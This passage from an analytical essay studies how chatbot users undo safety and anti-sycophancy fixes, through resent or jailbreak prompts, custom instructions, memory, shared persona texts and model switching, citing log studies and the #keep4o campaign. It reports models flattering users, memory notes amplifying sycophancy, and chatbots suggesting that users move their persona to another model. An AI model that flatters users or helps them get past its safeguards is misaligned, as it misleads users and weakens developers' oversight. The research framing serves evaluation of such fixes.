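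GPT-3.5-turbo was the odd case. Its users seemed to write again more often after a refusal, by 8.2 points, though the uncertainty range is −5.9 to +22.2. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% were retries or escalations to evasion, the same share as in all 13 cases together. However, 41% of the follow-ups after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other case, and Kireyev interprets these as retries of the same request. When he compared only conversations by different users, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points, so a group of persistent people, whom a company tracking only engagement would have counted as satisfied, probably produced most of the apparent increase.

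### Do evasion attempts follow refusals?

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that, at least among people who ask for stories, jailbreaking mostly doesn't follow the order usually assumed, in which a person asks plainly, gets a refusal and then looks for a way round it.

Researchers found 275,635 story prompts in WildChat and looked for edited versions of the same prompt. They put two prompts in the same group if their openings shared at least half of their three-word sequences. Within each group, they linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one, which gave 24,291 branching sequences of edits. The median sequence had three prompts, and the longest had 1,811. Two annotators checked 100 pairs of prompts and agreed with the grouping every time.

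Refusals make people resend prompts. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that came after a refusal were unchanged resends within two hours, compared with 8% of those that came after another kind of reply. The comparison is within the same users, so it doesn't just reflect a few people who resend everything. If the 8% is a fair guide to what users would have done anyway, nearly half of the resends after refusals would have happened without the refusal.

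For the average user, about 36% of resends escaped refusal. These users hadn't improved their prompt, so some of the successes were presumably due to the same chance variation that Kireyev relied on. If 17% of the next prompts are resends and 36% of those succeed, one round of resending reverses about 6% of the refusals that people follow up with another version of the prompt. This is only an order of magnitude, because further rounds would raise it and the two percentages are averages over different groups. If users reacted to a fix in the same way, resending would be a small part of the offset share.

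Evasion follows a different pattern, usually starting before any refusal in the sequence. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83.1% of the sequences containing a jailbreak prompt, the first such prompt opened the sequence, so it can't have been a reaction to a refusal of that version of the story. At most 17% of first attempts could have been reactions to an earlier refusal in the same sequence, and some of those will have come after ordinary replies.

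The 83.1% figure may be too high. If someone rewrites a refused request heavily, the new version may share too few words with the old one, and the method will treat it as the start of a new sequence. Users may also have learned from refusals of other stories, weeks earlier or on another service, and now include the evasion out of habit, which would make it a delayed response to refusals. And the language model that assigned the labels sometimes applied them to text that lacked the feature. Still, the error would have to be very large before most evasion looked like an immediate reaction.

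Creo and colleagues found a compatible result over a longer period. In WildChat, the toxicity of the assistant's replies fell in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models, and mostly stayed lower, while the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. If users had responded to the stricter models by pushing harder, their messages might have changed too. But people can push harder without becoming more toxic, and these were early models, so the result is only weak evidence that the update's effect lasted.

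How an evaluator should count evasion after a fix depends on when the evasion began. If a person opened every story with the same evasive text before the fix and still does so afterwards, her attempts don't belong in the offset share. If the text still works on the new model, the fix had a smaller direct effect on her, and a replay of her old prompts would include that smaller effect.

Long sequences of edits aren't good evidence of evasion either. Sequences with sexual or similarly explicit content were 1.78 times as large as other sequences by the same users. Models refused about 23% of explicit prompts, against 1.9% of the rest, but refusals don't account for all of the extra length. Among sequences with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. These users seem to have been more interested in the material, and kept asking for variations on it.

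### Why one conversation is too small a unit

When Deshmukh and colleagues linked a prompt to an earlier version, the two were in different conversations 94.2% of the time. People had opened a new chat and pasted in an edited prompt. An analyst who looks at each conversation separately would mistake most of these edits for new requests.

The percentage doesn't cover every kind of revision. The study excluded requests within a chat to change a finished story, and it dropped prompts of fewer than 20 words, which removes most quick follow-ups. Long story prompts are also easy to copy and reuse, whereas someone arguing with an assistant about his sister is more likely to stay in the same chat. Still, the figure shows that, for at least one popular use, a count within conversations is most likely to miss the most deliberate revisions.

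This changes how to read Kireyev's result, which comes partly from the same log. He counted users as disengaged if they didn't write again in the conversation where they met the refusal. Some of them will have opened a new chat and asked again. One pair he describes is ambiguous in this way. The same user sent the same prompt twice in one month, abandoned the conversation where the model refused and continued the one where it answered. In the log, the conversation with the refusal looks as if the user gave up. In the three largest samples he checked, 77 to 84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address.

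When Kireyev paired only prompts from different addresses, the two GPT-4 versions he tested still showed a fall at least as large. So people do stop writing in a conversation after a refusal, but nobody knows how many give up altogether. Logs can also make satisfied users appear to have given up. In the design tool described earlier, users who exported their work after leaving the chat appeared in a new session. The analysis counted them as having abandoned the assistant until the developers linked the two records.

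Linking conversations to individual users is difficult because WildChat identifies people only by hashed IP addresses, and the same prompt often appeared under several of them. Deshmukh and colleagues merged those addresses, assuming that one person was switching networks, though they accept that some prompts may have circulated among different people. WildChat is also an unusual sample. People who agree to publish their chats in return for free access may be more technically minded than most, and some may have come to send prompts they wouldn't send from a personal account. A developer with user accounts could produce much better figures for its own service, but little of that data is public.

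### Does the wording of a refusal matter?

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people in the United States rated a total of 3,840 chatbot replies. Each participant read requests to a chatbot and was asked to imagine having a particular motive, either harmless or malicious. The chatbot then refused flatly, refused with a reason, steered towards a safer subject, gave general information without usable detail, or complied in full.

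Participants liked full compliance best, whatever motive they imagined having. Among the other replies, they rated general information highest and flat refusals lowest, with refusals that gave a reason and attempts to redirect them in between. Compared with full compliance, general information lowered scores on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The best predictor of all the ratings was whether the reply matched what the participant had expected. After a fix, the people who used the old version most will tend to have the least accurate expectations, so they may react worse to a refusal than these participants did.

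Zheng and colleagues measured willingness to return, but participants couldn't send a second message, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have tried again. Kireyev's logs give a little evidence of what users actually do. For the GPT-4 version released in November 2023, short refusals lowered re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This fits the experiment, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of request. We also can't tell whether the extra people who stayed after a long refusal had accepted it or had found something in it to argue with.

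Vague, partial answers could help a fix last in some cases and undermine it in others. In the experiment, such answers left out the details without an open refusal. A user who doesn't notice may leave satisfied, while another may conclude that the assistant misunderstood and explain the request again, which would appear in the log as clarifying. Nobody has tested which is more common. Such replies are also hard to classify. In one of Kireyev's samples, with GPT-4o-mini, the first judge labelled some replies as refusals, and the second judge labelled 82% of those as compliance. Kireyev attributes this to a style full of soft refusals.

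Refusals have changed a good deal since most of these logs were recorded. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Of the replies that didn't comply, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o mostly gave no reason, while newer models more often explained what was wrong with the request, and many offered help with something else. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%.

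The added reasons should make refusals easier to accept, judging by Zheng and colleagues' results. But a reason can also criticise the user, and Li and colleagues suggest that people who feel condemned may contest the refusal. They studied only the models' replies, not users, so it isn't clear whether people retry more or less often than they did in 2023.

The disappearance of apologies can also mislead anyone comparing logs from different years. A program that finds refusals by looking for an apology would have caught nearly all of those early-2024 refusals but would miss almost all of the recent ones, so it could report that refusals had vanished when they had only stopped including apologies. Retries can vanish from a log too, because a user who has saved a successful wording as a standing instruction no longer makes a second attempt.

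## Custom instructions, memory and shared personas

A man who has quarrelled with his sister can ask the assistant to take his side each time, or he can write once in ChatGPT's settings that he values loyalty and is tired of hearing the other side of family arguments. ChatGPT adds that text to every conversation, so afterwards he only has to ask for help with a letter. His message looks like anybody else's because the text that steers the assistant is in his settings.

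When OpenAI launched custom instructions in July 2023, Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, published the wording that ChatGPT placed around them, which another developer had got it to reveal. The user's profile went into the system prompt with a note that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and the model had to consider first whether it applied. Stored memories usually reach the model in a similar way. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest design as

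p = [M ∥ q]

where M is the text of the memories, q is the user's current message, and the model reads one after the other. Someone who rephrases a request changes q. A standing instruction leaves q alone and changes the text that comes before it, so an analyst who reads only users' messages won't see it.

A standing instruction also differs from rephrasing in effort, because the user writes it only once. In the steering model, the user who wanted a level of 0.8 from a default of 0.2 had a loss of 0.12 in every conversation, even after steering as much as was worthwhile. Suppose a standing instruction would take him straight to 0.8 for a one-time effort F. Over n conversations, his total loss is 0.12n with rephrasing and F with the instruction, so the instruction is better once n exceeds F/0.12. If F is 1.2 (again an invented number), the instruction is better after ten conversations. Using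 it raises his offset share from two thirds to one.

Real instructions may not work so well. OpenAI warned at launch, in *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, that the assistant might overlook instructions or apply them where the user didn't intend. It also blocked users from saving instructions that broke its usage policies, though it would presumably have allowed a request for loyalty.

### Settings and advice that developers supply

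After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI pointed users who disagreed with ChatGPT's default behaviour to custom instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says these are available on every plan and apply to all chats immediately. The newsletter writer sfeilden reports in *Custom Instructions Should Be Managed Like Mission-Critical Prompts* that OpenAI raised the limit on paid plans from 1,500 to 5,000 characters in July 2026, which is enough to describe a persona in detail.

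OpenAI added simpler controls in late 2025. It introduced the Professional, Candid and Quirky styles with GPT-5.1. About a month later, on 19 December, it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that users can set each of these to more, less or default. OpenAI said that feedback from people who had wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped the customisation options for its newer models.

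OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates each setting with a reply to someone who wants tips for a job interview. The warmer reply starts with encouragement, while the less warm one gives much the same advice in a neutral tone. A request for interview tips contains nothing to agree or disagree with, so these examples can't show whether the warm setting also makes ChatGPT more likely to tell the man that he was right about his sister. An evaluator would have to try the setting on requests like his.

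In *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, advises people who are losing a model they liked to turn on memory, let Claude search past chats, and define a custom style. It also recommends projects, which are workspaces with their own instructions and background material. Users who can't describe what they miss can ask Claude to write instructions for itself based on the conversations they most appreciated. Anthropic adds that these methods can only partly reproduce an old model.

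That last suggestion makes F very small, because the user doesn't have to know what to write. But it selects conversations by how much the user liked them, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly and often describe them as objective. Someone who wants an old model's honesty back could therefore end up with instructions based on the times it agreed with him. This is only a guess, and the same method would work well for the novelist if she liked the old model for its friendly tone.

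### How memory and long context affect agreement

Users can also end up with standing instructions without deciding to. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks instead of their usual one. Each student wrote an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?"

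Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short memory profile that a program had extracted from it. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
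|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Some of the effect of long conversations had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, machine-written chats of the same length still raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to exclude its gibberish answers,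 which occurred in many of the long contexts.

The results were different for political explanations. The students rated how closely explanations from Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views, and their conversation history made no significant difference on average. The match was closer only when the model could infer the student's politics from the conversation. A test of one kind of sycophancy may therefore miss how memory affects another kind.

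None of these students was trying to restore a removed behaviour. If flattery returns after a fix as memories build up, it counts towards the offset share only for people who turned memory on because of the fix, as someone following Anthropic's advice might.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, studied failures inside memory systems. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality, a language model played a user who argued for a plausible wrong answer in a chat with an assistant. Other models then answered the same question with no context, with the full chat, or with notes on the chat from one of three commercial memory systems. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions a model got right without context but then answered with the user's mistake.

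On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the full chat, 18.1% with notes from a system called Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on the science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate never exceeded 3.7%. Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged 47 tokens, or about two sentences.

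The notes did so much damage because they tended to keep the user's opinion without the assistant's objection. In one comparison, the assistant in the original chat either supported the user's mistake or criticised it. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, criticism lowered the later sycophancy rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, the rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. It fell sharply, to 6.9%, only when the user had also admitted the mistake.

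This could weaken a fix that teaches an assistant to push back. The man with the prime numbers might hear an objection today and not accept it. If the memory keeps his theory but not the objection, the assistant starts tomorrow's conversation on his side again, and the loop is already further along than it would be without memory, even though he has done nothing new.

Pulipaka and colleagues report even higher rates. They tested 18 models on 200 pairs, each combining a set of memories with a question that deserved a neutral answer. The median model failed 97.8% of the pairs. GPT-4o failed 88%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate at 59%. These rates are a poor guide to how often memory causes flattery in ordinary use, because the team used a search algorithm to find pairs that made models fail, and counted a pair as a failure if even one of three replies was bad. They are more useful for comparing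 models and for showing that the problem continues in recent ones. Failures fell substantially when the team switched the memories off.

These experiments make it more plausible that memory increases sycophancy broadly, which OpenAI had no evidence for in 2025. But none of them tested ChatGPT's own memory feature, because researchers can't reach it through the API. They also tested the effect of stored beliefs and personal details, not of a user's deliberate request for agreement. GPT 5.1's steady results in the students' dilemmas suggest that a profile doesn't always sway a model, but the model might still comply if a user wrote that he wanted support and no criticism.

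### Instructions that suppress a habit

People also use the same settings to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* presented the December controls as a remedy for readers who found it sycophantic. The remedy may be weak, because OpenAI describes its "less" settings as changing the tone while leaving the answer just as complete. The man could therefore get a less enthusiastic letter that still blames his sister for everything.

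Bensal and colleagues tested a written warning, although developers rather than users would have added it. It told the model that its memories might be opinions or misconceptions, and that it should answer as a neutral observer. With Mem0's notes, the warning reduced sycophancy on the moral questions by about a third, from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a summary that recorded both sides of the chat reduced it by about two thirds, from 41.0% to 12.8%. The warning also slightly reduced accuracy on a separate test of recall, from 73.6% to 72.6%, while the summary didn't.

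Stricter control over memory can reduce sycophancy but make models much worse at using helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only memories that closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. The best balance came from an automatically optimised prompt that told models to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for a similar balance by checking whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires.

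A user could paste a warning like this into custom instructions, and many will have their own version. After a fix, some will delete it because they no longer need it, like the woman in the earlier example. An evaluator therefore has to record what an instruction asked for as well as when it changed.

### Personas that users pass to one another

Some standing instructions come from other users. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Adele Lopez published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes people who believed they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot, usually one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. Nearly all the cases she could trace began in ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. She found almost none before January 2025 and a burst at the start of April. The burst started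 before OpenAI released ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats on 10 April, although some users credited that feature.

Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text that these users share. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a character of this general type. A "spore" is a longer collection of information about one particular character, which a user keeps so that the character can reappear in a new chat or on another model. Users write guides to making spores, detailed enough for people without technical skills to follow. Lopez says users fairly often move a character to another company's model, and that the chatbot often suggests the move.

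Her post is good evidence that people circulate these texts and that some users think a character can be moved, but it doesn't show how common this is. She looked for accounts that posted about such characters, so she would have missed people who tried to move one, failed and said nothing. She also didn't know how many users there were to draw from. The people she found may also differ from other ChatGPT users. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, so these are impressions.

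It is also unclear how much the texts themselves contribute. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a character with what she judged to be the right feel. The test was small and informal, and she believes almost any model will produce such a character if the user tries, so a seed may add little to what an interested user would get by asking in his own words. Her trials also can't show that a particular character survived the move to a new model, since a spore could bring back a name, some symbols and a style while the new model behaves quite differently.

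The timing also doesn't settle whether seeds and spores worked well on other models. Lopez saw the activity decline noticeably from August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and one might expect a smaller drop if they had. But GPT-4o was back for paying users within days, so its removal may not explain a lasting decline. Some people had also already lost interest for other reasons, most often because something the chatbot told them was too blatantly false.

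She compares the characters to parasites that spread through their users. A commenter objected that this ignores users' beliefs, since anybody who thought a chatbot was a conscious being in trouble would try to help it. The objection matters for predicting workarounds because, in the steering model, people give up when the effort outweighs the benefit to themselves, but someone who believes he is rescuing a friend may put up with far more.

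A proper test would give copies of a new model a spore, a different persona text of the same length, or nothing, and then hold the same conversations with each copy. Judges who didn't know what each copy had been given could rate how closely its character resembled the original. The test should separately record how often each copy endorsed false or grandiose claims. If the spore brought back the style but not the endorsements, its owner might be satisfied and the fix would still be working.

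### What to count

An evaluator with access to a service's records can start by counting how many people turned warmth up, added an instruction asking for support or switched memory on after the fix, and comparing that with the usual number over the same length of time. The evaluator needs to count changes in the other direction separately, because a total would mix people who want more flattery with people who want less. Some people also change a new setting only to try it out. Someone who turned warmth up in the last days of 2025 may have done so because they had just heard that the setting existed.

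Texts that appear almost word for word on many accounts suggest that users are copying from one another. The method that Deshmukh and colleagues used to group story prompts could be adapted to find them. If a group of similar instructions asks for the behaviour that a fix removed, and the group grows quickly in the weeks after the fix, users are probably sharing a workaround. But people who ask a model to write their instructions may get similar wording without any contact, and people who share an idea may each put it in their own words. Custom instructions can contain personal details, which the evaluator should remove before comparing accounts.

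To test whether the instructions work, which neither count measures, the evaluator can give the old and new models the same user prompts, with and without the instruction. The numbers below are invented.

| Rate of the target behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| New model | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The effect of a custom instruction depends on when the user wrote it. Consider a user who has an instruction in place and whose rate of the behaviour after the fix is 0.44. If he added the instruction because of the fix, his rate was 0.50 before the fix and would have fallen to 0.20 without the instruction. The direct effect of the fix was therefore 0.30, and he undid 0.24 of it, an offset share of 80%. If he had used the instruction all along, his rate fell from 0.60, so the direct effect was only 0.16, and his offset share is zero because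 he changed nothing. The two cases can't be distinguished from records that show only his current settings.

Comparing people who have such instructions with people who don't is no substitute for the replay, because the two groups differed before anyone wrote an instruction. People who use the assistant a lot reach the break-even point of F/0.12 sooner, and people whose wishes are far from the default benefit more from an instruction. People who write instructions are also more likely to know where the settings are. Someone who asks for support in family arguments probably has more of those arguments to discuss, and would have received more flattery than average even without an instruction.

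The comparison can even make an instruction that reduces flattery appear to increase it. People who tell an assistant to stop flattering them may do so because their usual questions attract a lot of flattery. Even if the instruction halves that flattery, they might still get more than people who never gave the instruction.

Following the same people over time avoids this problem but introduces another. Users tend to change a setting after an unusually bad week, and the following week would probably have been better even without the change. Replaying the same prompts without the instruction avoids both problems, at least for those prompts, because the user and the questions stay the same.

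An evaluator also has to decide whether to average over people or over conversations. Suppose 4% of users write an instruction that undoes 80% of the fix, the direct effect is the same size for everyone, and nobody else responds. The offset share is about 3% when averaged over users. If those users account for 15% of all conversations, it is 12% when averaged over conversations.

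## Switching models, and pressing the developer to bring the old one back

A user who can't get the old replies back by rewording prompts or changing settings can still leave or complain. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and applied them to any organisation whose performance gets worse. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, reviews research that applies the distinction to online platforms. People are more likely to protest together when a company decides on its own, gives them few real ways to be heard and is hard to leave.

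The man who quarrelled with his sister can move to another assistant without affecting anyone else's replies, but if he and others persuade the developer to make the default more flattering again, people who never asked for the change will get it too.

### Where users can go

The easiest way to switch is to pick an older model from the same menu. This is both a workaround and a migration, because the user changes models but stays within the service, so an evaluator has to be careful not to count it twice. Chats, memories and custom instructions stay in place. But the developer decides who gets the older model and for how long. When GPT-4o came back in August 2025, one person in Lai's sample wrote that they had "lost Solace", apparently a companion, because their team account didn't include the model.

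OpenAI now keeps older models in the menu for a limited time. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* reports that the company will generally retire models two generations back, to free computing capacity for newer ones. Some users have asked for a permanent menu of old models, even if it came with usage limits or an extra fee.

A model removed from the menu may still be available through the developer's API, but the user pays by the amount of text rather than by the month and needs a program to chat through. The price may not be much of an obstacle. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Someone who sends 50 messages a day, each carrying 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation, and gets 300-token replies would pay about 46 cents a day, or $14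 a month.

The larger problem with using the old model through the API is that it lacks ChatGPT's memories, past chats and system prompt, so it may not sound the same. It may also be a different version. Someone who misses the GPT-4o of summer 2025 can get only the November 2024 version that Wu found in the API, which might flatter users more or less than the one they miss.

OpenAI eventually retires models from the API too. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 and o3 stop working there on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. Versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own examples stop working on the same day.

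Other companies sell access to people who don't want to set anything up themselves. In February 2026 Futurism described just4o.chat, a service that appears to have opened in November 2025 and is marketed as the "platform for people who miss 4o". A tutorial shows users how to import their memories from ChatGPT and includes a checkbox labelled "ChatGPT Clone". The service's terms mention "older GPT-4o checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If the service gets these through OpenAI's API, it will lose them when OpenAI withdraws them.

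Under the same terms, users accept a long list of risks, including emotional harm, social isolation, dependency and compulsive use. Companies often list unlikely risks to protect themselves, so the list isn't evidence that these harms occur. But a user who switches to the service loses whatever protections against them OpenAI has built into its newer models. Futurism found other attempted copies of GPT-4o but gave no user numbers for them.

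Switching to a competitor's model takes more work if the user wants it to resemble the old one. Futurism found people exchanging tips for making Claude and xAI's Grok write like GPT-4o. These tips presumably work much like the shared personas that Lopez described, and may likewise restore only the style. Some people have also published "training kits" that they claim will let others fine-tune a different model to match GPT-4o's personality.

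The most laborious option is to run a model on one's own machine. This requires an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and a computer that can run it. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so the user has to use an imitation, perhaps made with a training kit, but no developer can change or retire it. Few campaigners asked for this. Of the 27,560 posts in which Wu found a specific demand, 976 (3.5%) called for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes releasing the weights.

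### When leaving is worth the effort

The steering model from earlier can show how exits and workarounds depend on each other. The user who wanted a flattery level of 0.8 still had a loss of 0.12 per conversation after rewording his requests. Suppose another service would give him 0.8 straight away, but moving takes a one-time effort S. Moving is then better if he expects more than S/0.12 further conversations, which is 50 when S is 6.

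Suppose the developer makes rewording harder, raising the effort parameter c from 0.5 to 3. Among users like him who stay, the offset share falls from two thirds to one quarter, so the fix seems to work much better. But his loss from staying rises to 0.27 per conversation, and moving becomes worthwhile after only about 22 conversations. Blocking workarounds can therefore lead people to leave the service.

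In the previous section, a standing instruction that brought the man to 0.8 took an effort of 1.2, much less than switching models. If the developer lets such instructions work, the man may have little reason to leave, and he stays under any rules that users can't switch off, such as OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional reliance. For this reason, a developer that cares about the man, and not only about its own statistics, might reasonably tolerate some workarounds.

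These numbers are invented, and the two services in the model are equal in every other way. Real users also care about price, how good the assistant is at everything else, and what they would lose by switching.

### What users can't take with them

Data import makes S smaller. Wu cites Engels, who argued that people who can't take their data to a rival become locked in and lose bargaining power when a service changes. A tool that copies memories to another assistant therefore helps even people who never use it, because it makes their threat to leave more believable.

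However, imported text may not preserve what people valued in the old model. According to ASCII.jp, Reddit users facing the loss of GPT-5.6 said moving documents and settings couldn't reproduce the pace of its conversation or how it felt to write with. The novelist might move her notes and drafts in an afternoon but still spend weeks learning how to get useful criticism from a new model.

Whether people move an AI companion to another service also depends on what they think the companion is. Lai describes Banks's study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users thought their companion was portable and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others felt that it belonged to that one app and grieved for it as if it had died. An import tool would help the first group but might offend the second.

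Replika is the best-known early case of a developer changing a companion while keeping the app open. In February 2023 its developer, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article in Harvard's news service, reports that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. This change, meant to protect minors, gave many adults a reason to look for a way around it. Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025, and the app is still banned there.

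Boles was reporting on a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues that compared this change with the launch of GPT-5. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and people in both communities wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and about 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

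The larger rise for Replika makes sense for an app that people use for intimate relationships, but the two cases differ in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, and it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. Most of the 30 days after the launch therefore came after the restoration, and the first reaction may have been stronger than the 30-day average. Some of the negative ChatGPT posts were probably also about automatic model switching, which failed on launch day. De Freitas notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and that mentioning depression in a post isn't a diagnosis.

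Unhappiness doesn't show that users left. The angriest posts may come from people who are too attached to leave, and someone who switches to another app right away may never post again.

### What the GPT-4o posts show about leaving

The largest study of the campaign has the same problem. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts that 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them by main theme, reasons given for keeping GPT-4o, and demands. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, only 1,331 (2.32%) were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another service or using the API.

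The figure can't show that few people left, because each post received at most one theme. A complaint about OpenAI that ended with "I've moved to Claude" would probably count only as a complaint. Another 23% of posts didn't fit any theme. The hashtag also attracts people who want to keep GPT-4o, and people who have settled on another assistant have less reason to use it. Wu hasn't yet tested whether other coders would assign the same themes.

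Another result from the same study is more informative about why people might stay. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28.18% said that it had no equivalent. In Wu's partial check of this category, a human coder and the majority of five language models agreed well on a sample of 200 posts, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Many campaigners evidently thought the alternatives were poor, or at least said so. Someone who wants a model back has a reason to insist that nothing else will do, even after finding a tolerable substitute.

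Users also wanted GPT-4o for different reasons, which probably affect who can leave. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign, 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Users who miss a companion may not accept any other model as a replacement. It is easier in principle for those who need a tool, since they can switch to any model that does the job, although some had spent a long time learning how to get good results from GPT-4o. One post said it was maybe time to get used to Gemini, Google's assistant, but this shows at most an intention to switch.

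Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and 59% of them fitted none of the study's categories. They were also all in English. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X, and attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. If this reflects a real difference among users, a developer that reads only English complaints will underestimate how hard some people find switching.

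Naito attributes the gap to culture, suggesting that Japanese users tend to express a loss as the end of a relationship, while English speakers turn more to protest and jokes. But the gap could also come from who uses X in each country, or from how people write there rather than how they feel. Naito sorted the posts with the help of a language model and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. But the two sets of labels differed on 27 of the 150 posts, so the raw agreement was 82% and kappa must be lower than 0.82.

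The English figures also vary between studies of the same week. Naito found attachment in 38% of English posts and Lai in 27%. The two studies collected posts and defined attachment differently, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many GPT-4o users were attached to it. None of these studies followed a person from one service to another.

### Complaining until the developer changes something

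Pressing the developer has clearly worked at least once. User protests brought GPT-4o back within days in August 2025, and OpenAI later said that feedback from people who missed it had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Restoring an old model as an option affects only those who choose it, whereas changing the personality of a default model affects nearly everyone.

Suppose, in the steering model, that 5% of users are like the man who wants 0.8 and the other 95% accept the default. After a fix, the default is 0.2. The 5% protest, and the developer raises it to 0.4. The protesters were already steering, so their own level rises only from 0.60 to 0.67. Everyone else's doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, which accounts for about 98% of the total increase.

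This is a worst case, because a developer may be able to give protesters something other than the removed behaviour. If OpenAI was right that the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic, the majority of users, who had not complained, got an assistant that was friendlier but no more flattering. An evaluator should therefore measure the target behaviour again after every concession, using prompts from ordinary users as well as from those who complained.

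Only part of the campaign for GPT-4o was directly about undoing a fix. Among the posts with a specific demand, Wu found that users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to them or take responsibility in 46%, and wanted access to GPT-4o in 42%. They objected to interventions in how the model behaved, such as rerouting and safety mechanisms, in only 21%. A post could contain several demands, so the groups overlap. Restoring access to GPT-4o would also have brought back its flattery, whether or not users were asking for that.

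Lai argues that the way OpenAI made the change was a large part of the problem, because taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. To test this, Lai used lists of phrases to score how strongly each post described losing a choice, and to check whether it also used the language of rights. The lists shared no phrases, but the ideas are close, so someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on them is quite likely to mention consent in the same post, whatever first made them angry. Lai accepts that the data show associations rather than causes.

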